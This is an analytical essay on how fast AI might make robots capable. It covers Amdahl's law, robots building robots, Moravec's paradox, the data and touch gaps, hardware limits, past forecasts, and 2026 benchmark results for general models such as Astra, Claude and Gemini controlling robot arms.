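Amodei brought up Amdahl's law with Kamath to explain which business advantages would last, but it also shows how much slow physical testing could hold back a fast designer. If AI makes a share *p* of a process *s* times faster and leaves the rest alone, then

speed-up of the whole = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

In a hypothetical example, a new version of a robot takes 100 days to develop, with 60 for design and programming and 40 for building and testing. If AI does the design and programming ten times faster, the 60 days shrink to 6, but the other 40 remain. Development then takes 46 days, so it is about 2.2 times faster overall.

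| What AI speeds up | Days per version | Speed-up | Versions per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 1 | 3.7 |
| Design and programming, 10 times | 46 | 2.2 | 7.9 |
| Design and programming, 100 times | 40.6 | 2.5 (just under) | 9.0 |
| Design and programming, 10 times; building and testing cut to 10 days | 16 | 6.3 | 22.8 |

Speeding up the design work alone can't make the whole process more than 2.5 times faster, because 40 days of building and testing remain. The speedup in the last row is much larger because simulation and parallel testing have cut those 40 days to 10. People who disagree about how fast AI could improve robots are therefore largely disagreeing about whether building and testing can take less time.

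The law applies to software too. In February 2026 Amodei told Patel that coding models were making the work perhaps 15–20% faster overall, up from about 5% six months earlier, although some of Anthropic's engineers had stopped writing code. By the formula, eliminating a sixth of the work and leaving the rest unchanged would produce a 20% gain. Amodei expected the figure to keep rising as Anthropic removed the other obstacles.

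Whoever does the slow part of a task becomes more valuable. In The Singju Post's transcript, Amodei says that a person who does only 5% of a task while AI does the other 95% becomes 20 times more productive, which follows from Amdahl's law (1/0.05 = 20). He adds that it gets harder once AI does 99%. The law therefore supports his advice to look for work in the physical world, but it also weakens that advice over time, because the more a bottleneck costs companies, the more they will pay to remove it.

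### Control, programming and design

The amount of building and testing left to do depends on whether AI controls an existing robot, writes and trains the software that runs one, or designs a new robot body.

Control has the shortest delay, because nothing has to be manufactured and a better model could run the same arm on the day of its release. A humanoid needs hundreds or thousands of small corrections a second to stay upright, too fast for today's large models. In *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog*, Michael expects large models to start by making the larger decisions and leaving the moment-to-moment movement to smaller policies. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on an MIT website, argues that the newest models could soon be quite competent in this role.

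AI could improve robot software by building more realistic simulators, by working out from existing videos which movements a robot should make, or by inventing better training methods. Michael thinks any of these could let robots advance suddenly without much new real-world data, so forecasts based on how fast robot companies collect data might be too slow. This would cut the 40 days in the example, but only as far as the simulations are accurate, and even friction is hard to simulate well.

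Michael isn't certain that better general models will help robotics. Robot companies mostly use small models to recognise objects and understand instructions, and these are already good enough, so a new Claude or GPT doesn't automatically produce a better robot. Coding agents also hadn't dramatically sped up robotics by August 2026, which Michael considers possible evidence that there is no substitute for slow data collection. Ordinary robot training might also succeed first, and then help from general models would hardly matter.

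New robot bodies take the longest, because people have to make the parts, assemble them and find out what breaks. A newly designed hand may need new gears, which may need a new production line. Better control software could still help indirectly by giving companies more reason to build bodies. Binder argues that companies have hardly tried to build general-purpose ones because no software could make good use of them.

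Amodei's phrase "building robots" most naturally refers to making their bodies, which is where AI's speed helps least. If his argument is right, AI would advance robotics fastest by improving how robots are controlled, which involves no building.

### Robots that build robots

Robots could also speed up the building and testing of new robots by helping to do it. Forethought calls the possible result an industrial explosion, in which machines supply the labour to make more machines and physical production grows faster and faster. Forethought researchers Davidson and MacAskill divide it into three phases in *When will AI transform the physical world?* AI first directs human workers, then machines copy themselves without human labour, and finally factories build things with atomic precision. Davidson and MacAskill think the case for self-improvement is stronger in physical industry than in software,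 and they discuss the case for an economy that doubles every week.

Nothing close to that has ever happened in factories, but it does happen in nature. A reader commenting on Forethought's article notes that fruit flies can double their total mass in one to three days, and proposes biological robots that do the same. Like the human hand, the fly shows that such a thing can exist, but not whether anyone could manufacture it.

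*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts a fairly gradual start, because people would have to help build the first sophisticated general-purpose robots, although AI could design them and manage the workers.

Binder has calculated how fast the later phase might go, using US government tables from 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. The calculation replaces human labour with robots and computer chips and reinvests the output in growth. Physical output then doubles about once a year, or in well under two years if construction delays are included. Even a tenfold increase in the cost of the robots and chips would make little difference. Today's economy can't grow like this because extra factories would have no workers to staff them. Few robots exist yet, so the change would start slowly, and electricity generation would take about four years to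 double for the first time.

But Binder's calculation assumes that AI can already do the physical work, which is what Amodei's argument is meant to establish. Clumsy robots that build more clumsy robots would provide more practice data and cheaper machines, but they would not necessarily become more dexterous. Having robots build robots would make capable ones plentiful much sooner, but the prospect of this is only weak evidence that robots will become capable.

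The growth from robots building robots might also fade out. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a test for AI research that carries over fairly well to robots, which is how many times the result doubles when the total effort put in so far doubles. If the answer is below one, each advance gains too little to cover the effort the next one needs, so growth slows. Robots also have to pass a cruder test. Over its working life, each one must do more than one robot's worth of the work of making robots, from mining to assembly, or the population will shrink unless people make up the difference.

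Lee is sceptical mainly because of repairs. He said a robot isn't economically viable if a motor in its elbow wears out after a week and the whole machine has to go back to the factory. He was arguing with Cotra rather than with Forethought or Binder, and about a harder goal than Amodei's. That goal was AI with its own mines, factories and robots, which could keep growing even if every human died. Cotra thought this more likely than not within ten years. Lee gave it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his middle estimate was 50 years.

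He also thought that the last bit of human work would be hard to eliminate. A robot might do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, but somebody would have to be in Chile to do the rest, and the same is true of telephone poles and crawl spaces all over the world. He guessed that tens of millions of people would still be necessary. Binder answers objections of this kind by arguing that if people must still do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it runs out of workers, because automation has freed everyone who used to do the other 19. Binder expects that engineers will probably have automated the last task too by then. This works if the freed workers can get to the remaining tasks and do them. AI instructions through an earpiece might make up for a lack of skill, but an office worker in Ohio would still have to move to Chile to work at the mine.

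In *Toward deep automation*, the engineer Eric Drexler expects AI to transform manufacturing, but he says that machines making machines doesn't mean "hordes of robots building more robots". He calls the idea of humanoids simply replacing factory workers cartoonish. If most of the growth comes from specialised machinery, an industrial explosion could happen without producing a robot that can get a patient out of bed.

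The loop also can't start until there are many capable robots. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's speed into force at a joint. Current world output could supply only about 500,000 humanoids a year. If robots suddenly become very useful and demand jumps at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière consider production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and more than 15 million possible only if things go unusually well.

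These figures are based on the assumption that ordinary human engineers and managers run the expansion. They mostly exclude robots building robots, which Denain and Rivière expect to matter only after the first few waves of production. On that schedule, robots building robots would contribute little within the year or two that Amodei mentioned to Patel, but could contribute a great deal over the following decade.

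## Why physical work has been hard for machines

Millions of robots would achieve little if they stayed clumsy, and robots have always been clumsy. In 1961 Heinrich Ernst, a doctoral student at MIT, got a computer-controlled arm to pick up and stack blocks. Rodney Brooks, an MIT roboticist who co-founded iRobot, maker of the Roomba vacuum, writes in his September 2025 essay *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* that handling objects has been hard for every robotics researcher since. He points out that the usual robot hand is still a pair of parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the mid-1960s.

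### Moravec's paradox

Over the same decades, computers became very good at things that people find difficult. In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. People now call this contrast Moravec's paradox.

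Researchers discovered by accident that physical tasks were harder for computers than reasoning. According to Moravec's *The Universal Robot* (1991), computers could prove theorems and solve calculus problems by 1965. In the early 1970s, groups at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to their computers. The reasoning programs did about as well as first-year university students, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. By 1991, Carnegie Mellon had two desk-sized computers that ranked among the world's top 100 chess players, but someone had to type in the moves. A robot that could find and move the pieces would still have been complicated and unreliable.

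Moravec's explanation was evolution. For hundreds of millions of years, survival depended on seeing and moving, so large parts of the brain became efficient at both. People don't notice how good they are at this because everyone else is good at it too. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and Moravec thought people were rather bad at it but had nothing better to compare themselves with. If he was right, how hard a task feels is a poor guide to how much computation it requires.

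Moravec also tried to measure the difference. By comparing the circuits of the retina with computer programs that detect edges and motion, he estimated that matching one retina would take a billion calculations a second. He scaled this up to ten trillion for the whole brain, about the combined power of 10,000 of the best supercomputers of the time. He reckoned that the average computer of 1991 was a million times better than a person at arithmetic and a million times worse at perceiving and moving. He therefore attributed the paradox mostly to a shortage of computing power, and expected it to end.

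The paradox has been unreliable as a law. If older skills were always harder to automate, computers should have struggled for much longer to recognise faces and voices, which they now do well. Some people doubted the idea from the start. The encyclopedia article *Moravec's paradox* quotes Allen Newell, a founder of AI research, describing it in 1983 as a myth that had grown up in the field.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that the paradox mainly describes which problems AI researchers find worth working on, and can't predict which ones will be hard. Telling whether a light is on is easy for people and machines alike, and forecasting the weather for a given day next year is hard for both. Neither attracts much research, so people remember the tasks where people and machines differ. If Narayanan is right, the paradox alone is no reason to expect plumbing to stay beyond AI for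 long, and an argument that it will has to point to specific obstacles.

### The 100,000-year data gap

Language models learned from text that people had already written for other reasons, but there was no similar collection of recorded robot movements. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated the size of this shortage in an editorial for the journal *Science Robotics*.

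Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, estimates that a person would need around 100,000 years to read or view all the words and images used to train a large model. Someone reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would get through about 13 trillion words in that time. Training a robot model requires video matched with the commands that moved the robot's motors. The largest such dataset that Goldberg knew of held about one year of data, which many people and robots took a little less than a year to collect. At that rate, robots would take 100,000 years to have as much data as language models.

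The figure is more useful as a measure of the shortage than as a forecast, because the rate of data collection can change. If companies collected one year of data this year and doubled the amount every year, they would have more than 100,000 years of data after 17 years. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. If each recorded eight hours a day, those robots could collect 100,000 years of data in about 19 years. A million robots recording for the same hours would need less than four months.

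No one knows whether robots need as much data as language models do. A toddler learns to stack blocks within a couple of years, though with a head start from evolution. Developers also build many robot models on top of language models, which have already learned what a cup is and what people use it for. Variety matters too, since 100,000 years of data from the same weld would teach a robot very little. Goldberg says this is partly why factories save so little of their robots' data.

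Most of the data so far comes from teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot through a task, such as folding a towel, by remote control. A computer records the video and the position of every motor, and the operator then repeats the task. This produces the right kind of data, but every hour of it takes at least an hour of someone's work.

Simulation is much cheaper than practice in the real world, and a robot can practise in thousands of virtual rooms at once. Goldberg says this works well for flying, walking and even backflips. It works badly for handling objects, because the result depends on tiny changes in friction and in the shape of whatever the gripper touches. An error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it. Even when the simulation looks right, robots trained in it often fail with real objects.

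YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, which would fill a third of the gap if robots could learn from it directly. But ordinary video is two-dimensional, and a robot needs to know where each of a cook's fingers was in three dimensions. Software can track the hands only approximately. Goldberg doesn't expect anyone to solve this in the foreseeable future.

Goldberg prefers to collect data from robots already in commercial use. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, has sorted more than 100 million parcels and gathered 22 years of data in four years, or about seven seconds per parcel. The robots drop a parcel a few times an hour, and a person helps. Waymo's driverless taxis also learn from their daily work. Both companies combine learned models with conventional engineering, such as explicit geometry and motion planning, to make their robots reliable enough to sell in the first place.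 Goldberg expects them to then move on to related skills, as Ambi did when it went from sorting parcels to stacking them.

Goldberg has a commercial interest in this approach, but 22 years of data is far more than the largest teleoperated dataset he mentions, which supports part of his case. It is less clear how many other skills robots would have to learn to get from stacking parcels to dressing a patient. He accepts that general-purpose robots will eventually be common and disputes only the date. *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026), an interview from January, also attributes the lack of a "ChatGPT moment" in robotics to the data shortage.

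Others reject the premise that more data will be enough. *Media Monitor* (2026), an October summary of an MIT Technology Review report, says that Jonathan Hurst of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics calls it fundamentally flawed. The AI researcher Yann LeCun likewise argues that the methods that worked for language don't work for robotics. If they are right, even data from a million robots recording all day might not be enough to make a robot competent.

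### Touch

In his essay, Brooks mainly attacks learning from video. In 2025 the humanoid makers Figure and Tesla both planned to train their robots on recordings of people doing ordinary tasks. Tesla's workers wore helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they folded T-shirts. The cameras could record where a finger was, but not how hard it pressed or whether the cloth was starting to slip.

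Some tasks don't need that information. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson on why robots fold towels well. The robot only has to pinch, lift and let go, an error of one to three centimetres does no harm, and a camera can show whether the towel is lying flat. Holson has also proposed tasks that any eight-year-old can do but that are much harder for robots, such as hanging up a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out or cleaning peanut butter off one's own hand.

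A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Some respond to the faint vibrations of an object beginning to slide. Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden filmed a woman taking a match from a box and lighting it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she repeatedly failed to pick up a match, fumbled to turn it round, and took about four times as long.

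Brooks also argues more generally that machine learning succeeded elsewhere by building on existing ways to represent or process data. Telephone engineers had already worked out which parts of a signal a listener needs, and developers of speech recognition gave their models sound in a similar form instead of raw sound. Image recognition borrowed part of its structure from the visual system of animals, and language models start from written words. But nobody has an established way of recording touch, storing it and playing it back. Brooks concludes that humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away from their first profitable use.

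He goes further about humanoids, writing that it is "pure fantasy thinking" to expect them to take over people's manual jobs and do them just as well for less money "any time within decades". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported the phrase in Fortune on 25 February, a day after Amodei's interview with Kamath came out.

The woman in the match experiment did light the match, which weakens the experiment as support for Brooks. She could still see the match and feel forces in the rest of her hand, and a robot could have both abilities. Binder's examples of amputees who weld with hooks weaken Brooks's case in the same way. But the woman took four times as long, which matters a great deal if the test is whether a robot outperforms most people who do the job. When a reader mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently, Brooks replied that she was a law clerk and that her dexterity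 was far below what factory work or nursing requires.

Another reader made a better objection. Sceptics had long argued that computers couldn't master language without experiencing the things words refer to, and language models then did so. Brooks concedes in the essay that this made his own head spin. Seemingly essential information that is missing may be recoverable from enough data of another kind. It is not yet known whether that holds for touch, and video of hands is a much poorer record of pressure than text is of language.

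In the comments, Brooks said he was objecting only to the plan to rely on ordinary cameras alone, not to the use of other sensors. He praises an MIT project in which a person wears a glove with a robot hand attached. The robot hand has touch sensors and copies the wearer's fingers, so the researchers can record movement and touch together. His case is therefore strong against what Tesla and Figure announced in 2025, but much weaker against Amodei, who never said that robots would learn from video or look like people. Brooks also has a stake in the argument, since his company makes wheeled warehouse robots and has had to explain to investors why they shouldn't wait for humanoids.

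### Speed

A glass that slides off a kitchen counter hits the floor in under half a second. To catch it, or to tighten its grip before the glass slips, a robot has to sense and react several times within that period.

Large AI models are too slow to control a robot in real time. Each fragment of their output takes billions of calculations, and the most capable models produce a lot of text before they decide on an action. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, reports that GPT-6 Astra, a general model that OpenAI released in September 2026, pauses for seconds at a time to work out its next movement. Google's RT-2, released in 2023, was also slow. It was the first vision-language-action model (VLA), a model trained on robot data to turn camera images and instructions directly into movements. Its largest version ran on four AI chips outside the robot and gave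 one to three commands a second. If a model is too big to fit inside the robot, the robot also can't function when the connection drops, unless a smaller model on board can take over.

The usual answer is to divide the work between a large model and a faster policy, as Michael expects. Google's SayCan, from 2022, used a language model to break a job such as cleaning up a spill into steps. The model's general knowledge let it choose a rag rather than a placemat, but separate software had to pick the rag up. *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (Yao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports that Astra completed more simulated tasks with a similar division, in which it could call on a trained policy, though precise work in close contact with objects remained unsolved.

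Researchers disagree about whether robots will keep using separate models for reasoning and movement. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Williams that one large model might eventually do both. Zeyu Shen of Princeton expects Astra to remain too slow and too unresponsive to sudden changes to "just take over everything". Either way, speed looks like the easiest of these obstacles to remove, because chips keep getting faster, developers keep finding ways to make small models do what large ones did, and a robot can work well without one model doing everything.

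### Hands, motors and falls

Durable robot hands are hard to build, and AI can't correct a bad grip if the hand has broken. In *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, a September survey, Newman (2026) gives the human hand roughly two dozen degrees of freedom. Some robot hands have 27, and some companies have fitted thousands of touch sensors into a single fingertip. But nobody has combined flexibility, sensitivity, strength and reliability in one hand, and the tiny sensors don't survive heavy use. Brooks says no one has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial work. More joints mean more small motors, gears or cables in a palm-sized space, and each of them can wear out.

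Computer chips improved quickly largely because engineers kept shrinking their parts. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes Brooks as saying that robots can't improve the same way, because a robot has to lift the same box however clever its designers are. Brooks guesses that today's robots are perhaps four times as large as they need to be, so shrinking them could cut their price to about a quarter, but no further.

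Batteries were once a bigger problem for mobile robots. In 1991 Moravec estimated that a robot needed about a third of its weight in lead-acid batteries to run for a day, and he hoped that lithium batteries, which are now common, would reduce that share. Legs still use a lot of energy, which is why Moravec expected the first useful robots to have wheels.

Legs also make robots dangerous. Doubling a robot's height, width and depth multiplies its mass by eight, and Brooks argues that the energy needed to keep it balanced rises at least as much. When the robot slips, its motors drive a lot of that energy into the legs, which can swing freely into people nearby if it falls. He advises people to stay three metres away from a full-size walking robot, but a patient couldn't keep that distance from a robot nurse. A commenter apparently from Agility described a 24-month plan for a robot that could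 safely work beside people in factories, which would mean around autumn 2027. Brooks replied that he didn't expect it that soon.

Engineers can avoid some of these problems by changing the robot or the work. Wheels make a fall less likely and let a robot carry more, although Newman notes that wheeled robots struggle with stairs and clutter. Warehouses have also changed the objects robots handle. Brooks describes how soft parcel packaging and suction-cup grippers developed together, until suction became the fastest way to pick up a parcel.

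### Homes and building sites

Suppose that ten features of a kitchen affect a robot's work, such as where the cutlery is, how the drawers open and how bright the light is, and that each can vary in ten ways. That makes ten billion possible kitchens (10¹⁰). No company can collect an example of each, so a useful robot must handle combinations it has never encountered.

According to *Media Monitor*, today's most advanced robots can do complex tasks that they have seen before but are very likely to fail at anything outside their training data. In one sign of progress, a model called π0.7, from the startup Physical Intelligence, nearly managed to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, which nobody had trained it to do. That suggests some ability to combine skills it had learned separately.

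Variation also affects what information a robot needs. Newman's examples include a stuck bolt, a child who runs into the kitchen, and a nursing home resident whose uneven step may be normal or a sign that they are about to fall. A robot could see that step clearly and still do the wrong thing because it lacks information about what is normal for the resident. Language models help here because they can read a care plan and have a good deal of common sense.

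People can help robots with some of the tasks they can't yet do alone. Waymo's remote staff guide a taxi when it encounters something unfamiliar, and home robots could get similar support. Companies could then sell the robots earlier and collect data from real homes, since robots too clumsy for homes can't learn from working in them. But the robots wouldn't count as working unaided until they rarely needed help.

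Newman warns against judging robots' abilities from videos. A video may show the only success in 100 attempts, in a room arranged to suit the robot, with cuts that hide the pauses.

### The record of forecasts

People have been predicting capable robots for decades. In 1983 a Wall Street analyst told TIME magazine that "the real market for personal robots is ten years away". In 2005 South Korea's information minister said every household in the country would have a robot by 2020. A chart titled "Robotics is always about a decade away" in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) plots the predicted dates from these and many other forecasts against the years in which people made them.

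In 1988 Moravec expected machines to equal people in perceiving, acting and reasoning within forty years. In 1991 he described robots that would clean bathrooms, weed lawns and cook gourmet meals between about 2000 and 2010. He thought that by the 2020s robots would rehearse a recipe in simulation before cooking it. Developers now train robots in simulation, so he was partly right about the method, but the robot cooks he described don't exist yet.

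Executives are still making such forecasts. *Media Monitor* reports that Elon Musk, whose company Tesla makes the Optimus humanoid, thinks it could go on sale to the public by the end of 2027. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in January 2026 that humanoids would match human ability within the year.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues nevertheless think that robots are coming this time. They point to driverless taxis, to VLAs that work in unfamiliar places, and to general models that can control robots though they weren't built to. Their paper, which is mainly about the safety of such models, was produced in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, and two of the four work there, so they aren't neutral judges of Amodei's view. But the logic is sound, because decades of failed predictions don't show that an invention will never come. Any invention that takes a century to arrive has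 a similar record.

A confident forecast is weak evidence. Suppose experts would predict capable robots soon 90% of the time if such robots were near, and 60% of the time if they weren't. Someone who thought the chance was 30% should raise it only to about 39% on hearing such a prediction. Amodei's standing as the head of an AI company therefore adds little support to his prediction, and its credibility depends mostly on his reasons.

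The record casts more doubt on the shorter of his two timelines. A rule of thumb from the mathematician Laplace gives something that has not happened in *n* years a chance of *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1) of happening in the next *m* years. General-purpose household robots have not arrived in the 43 years since the 1983 forecast, so the rule gives them about an 8% chance of arriving in the next four years and about a 53% chance in the next fifty. Four years from now is roughly the end of the range that Amodei's remarks to Patel imply. Counting from Ernst's arm in 1961 lowers the chances to about 6% and 43%.

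These percentages are only rough, because the rule ignores recent changes and household robots could arrive without being better than most workers. Judging by them, though, the history of robotics seems to be a good reason to doubt "another year or two" and only a slight reason to doubt "in the long run".

Moravec thought the first generation of useful robots would be possible once computers could do a billion calculations a second. Ordinary computers reached that speed around 2000, about when he predicted, but robots still couldn't cook. Amodei's argument also depends on removing one shortage, in his case of skill at designing and controlling robots. That is closer to what robots still lacked once computers were fast enough, but even if AI supplied as much of that skill as anyone wanted, the lack of a durable fingertip sensor could still hold robots back.

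## General AI models that control robots directly

When Amodei spoke to Kamath in February 2026, a company that wanted AI to move a robot arm normally trained a specialized model. Since September, general models such as GPT-6 Astra, Claude and Gemini have controlled arms without specialized training, and on some tests they have beaten the specialized models by a wide margin. They are still slow and expensive, and they often fail at tasks that require accuracy to within a few millimetres.

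### Two ways to give a robot a policy

One way to have AI control a robot is to train a specialist model, such as a vision-language-action model (VLA), on robot data. To make RT-2, Google started with a language model that could already interpret images. It then trained the model further on 130,000 robot demonstrations, according to Williams, so that it produced numbers for the gripper's next position and rotation. Some newer specialist models, called world-action models, also predict how the scene will change as the robot moves. Specialist models react quickly, but they depend on what their demonstrations covered, and robot data is scarce.

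The other way is to leave a general model as it is and connect it to the robot through a harness, which is software that passes camera images to the model and the model's commands to the motors. Language models have helped to run robots since SayCan in 2022, but they usually picked the steps and left the movements to other software. In *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天*, an article on the Chinese robot industry, the journalist 徐 (2026) quotes the Tsinghua University roboticist Xu Huazhe as saying that Astra can direct the movements too. It can tell the arm to move two centimetres to the right, and then a little further forward if the gripper misses.

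Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, describe a harness of this kind for a robot with two arms. When the task is to stack bowls, one cycle goes as follows:

1. The harness sends the model the instruction, pictures from a camera above the table and one on each wrist, and readings of where the arms and grippers are.
2. The model works out where the rim of a bowl is and replies with seven numbers for each arm. Three give the gripper's target position, three give its orientation, and one sets how wide to open it.
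3. Ordinary software calculates the joint angles that will put the gripper there. Roboticists call this inverse kinematics.
4. Two automatic checks trim the command if it exceeds the arm's limits or would move the arm too far at once.
5. The arm moves and the cameras take new pictures. The harness adds them to the record that the model sees before it chooses the next move.

The cycle repeats until the model reports that it has finished, gives up, uses all its moves or causes a hardware fault. The bowls were wider than the gripper could open, so the models had to pinch one side. The side was so thin that the gripper's reading looked the same whether it had caught the bowl or closed on air. Stronger models lifted the gripper to check, while weaker ones often misread the number and wasted moves trying to grasp bowls they already held.

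### What changed in September 2026

General models could already control robots before then, but badly. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, July 2026) reported tests of several language models on a robotic arm, a simulated humanoid, and simulated and real four-legged robots. Leet and colleagues summarise the results as showing that direct control was improving but was still less reliable than letting the models write, train or direct other policies.

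OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and promoted it as "the world's best computer use model", not as a robot controller. But its demonstrations included 3D models of a house, a circuit board and a car's transmission, which made people wonder whether it could also guide a robot. The following week, Thijs Simonian, who works on robotics at OpenAI, had Astra use a cheap robot arm to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. Williams calls the result, after five attempts, astonishingly good.

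Leet and colleagues offer better evidence than a video because they ran older and newer models on the same robot. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, closed its gripper without catching anything in 64% of its attempts, compared with 32–39% for Astra and two other strong models. The best speed rose from 12.4 completed steps an hour with GPT-5.6 Sol to 54.4 with Astra, although part of this gain probably came from a faster and more expensive version of OpenAI's service.

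Like Astra, Claude has improved. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues at Apple, 2026) tested different models in the same harness. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 35.2% of a set of simulated tasks, and the newer Opus 5.5 completed 82.8%. Since only the model changed, developers who improve a general model for other reasons may also be improving a robot controller.

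### Results in simulation

Those tasks are from RoboLab-120, a set of 120 for a simulated arm with a two-fingered gripper. Bagherieh and colleagues ran each task ten times, with no demonstrations or practice. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, completing 85.6%. On the public leaderboard, the strongest VLA had completed 49.2% and the strongest world-action model, FLUX 3 Action, 42.9%. When the instructions were vague, Gemini still completed 84.0%, but FLUX 3 Action fell to 28.4%.

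The harness gave the general models depth measurements and exact camera positions, which specialist models typically don't use. But Opus 5.5 completed 75.8% of the tasks with ordinary images alone, so the extra information explains only a small part of the gap. Bagherieh and colleagues also attribute 121 of Gemini's 173 failures to the test itself, either because the gripper couldn't get a normal hold on the object or because the automatic checker rejected a correct result. RoboLab-120 is therefore close to the point where its scores can't separate a good model from a better one.

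*Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (Jedlicki, Sethi and Yang, 2026) reports a Harvard test of Astra on RoboMME, a set of 16 simulated tasks that require memory. In one, the robot watches containers cover some coloured cubes and must then pick up the container hiding the green one. Astra succeeded in 92.1% of 800 episodes, compared with 90.5% for people and 60.8% for the best trained system on the leaderboard.

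The 18 human participants chose actions from a list rather than using their hands or steering the arm. A planner with access to the simulator's hidden data carried out the actions, so the human score measures how well people remembered and chose. Astra had to pick every position of the gripper itself, which was harder. When Jedlicki and colleagues gave Astra the same kind of list, it scored 77.8% with the benchmark's own instructions and 92.3% after they corrected one instruction and supplied more frequent images. The human score falls within the margin of error of Astra's main result, 90.1% to 93.8%. Astra seems to be about as good as people at remembering and choosing in these tasks, but the comparison doesn't show that it is better than people at physical work.

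### Results on real arms

Bagherieh and colleagues also tested Opus 5.5 on real robot arms, with nine trials of each of 12 tasks. The tasks included nesting cups, sorting tools, pouring cubes onto a plate and pushing blocks into a row with a spatula. Opus 5.5 succeeded in 104 of 108 trials, compared with 49 for FLUX 3 Action and 30 for π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence. The comparison did not include Physical Intelligence's newer π0.7.

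The rules favoured Opus slightly. If it bumped the arm into something and the arm stopped, the harness let it clear the fault and continue, while the same fault ended a specialist model's trial. When the researchers ended Opus's trials too, it succeeded in 94 of 108, still far ahead of the specialist models. Even 104 in 108 is not very reliable for work that involves many tasks. A robot with that success rate would complete 20 tasks in a row only about 47% of the time, if the failures were independent and it couldn't recover from them.

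Other tests on real robot arms gave much lower scores. Leet and colleagues tested nine models in 15 configurations on six tasks, with 20 trials of each and a limit of 40 moves. Gemini 4 Argon again had the best average score, 48.4%, and Opus 5.5 scored almost as high. The scores include credit for partial progress, so a model that put two of three objects in a safe but left the lid open got 50%. They had Astra grade every trial from the camera footage, which isn't ideal because Astra was also one of the models tested.

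The models usually identified the right next step. They lost marks because they ran out of moves or made a mistake they couldn't undo, such as squeezing the curved lid of a pen so that it shot out of reach. The five stronger models stacked the bowls in at least 70% of their trials, but no model ever stood two fallen bottles upright, partly because the arms had to stretch almost fully to reach them.

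XDOF, a robotics infrastructure company, runs a test called Ember-0 that has 16 tasks for two real robot arms and repeats each task 30 times. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of trials and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in 41.2% two months later. At picking up bread with tongs, success rose from 10% to 90%. The new model was also the first to tie a knot in a rope and to spread out a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts. These results are impressive because rope and cloth change shape whenever the robot touches them and the robot had no touch sensors, but first successes don't prove reliability.

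Two academic groups also found that success on real robot arms varied widely between tasks. In *Embo-Harness*, Wu, Liao and colleagues (2026) gave Astra five attempts at each of four tasks. It stacked blocks and packed fruit every time, but arranged flowers in a vase only three times and washed a dish twice, because it had trouble finding the small switch on the tap. In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026) found that Astra could reliably pick up objects and put them down elsewhere, but its overall success rate was 40% and it failed some tasks completely.

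### Why the scores differ so much

| Study | Robot | Tasks | Best result by a general model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bagherieh and colleagues | Real arm | Moving, sorting and nesting objects | 96.3% of trials |
| Jedlicki and colleagues | Simulated arm | Remembering and repeating | 92.1% of episodes |
| Bagherieh and colleagues | Simulated arm | 120 tabletop jobs | 85.6% of episodes |
| Wu and colleagues | Real arm | Blocks, fruit, flowers and dishes | 75% of trials |
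| Leet and colleagues | Two real arms | Six tasks in at most 40 moves each | 48.4% average progress |
| 量子位 | Two real arms | 16 tasks, some with rope, cloth or tools | 41.2% of trials |
| Zhou and colleagues | Real arms | Simple and more constrained tasks | 40% of trials |
| Yao and colleagues | Simulated robot with two arms | High-precision contact only | 11.3% of episodes |

The kind of task explains more of the differences in the table than whether the robot is real or simulated. Real robots are harder to control because their arms sag and their cameras shift slightly, but the highest score comes from a real arm. 徐's article cites tests by the evaluation group Robocurve in which Astra put a block into a bowl, where it could land anywhere, in 19 of 20 trials, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only two of 20.

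Limits on moves or time also lower the scores. Leet and colleagues think more moves would almost certainly have improved the results for every model, but they set a limit because a robot that finishes after 20 minutes is much less useful. They describe a study by Jia and colleagues in which Astra reached at least 80% in seven of eight set-ups, which included folding a towel and assembling parts, but took tens of minutes and cost tens of dollars.

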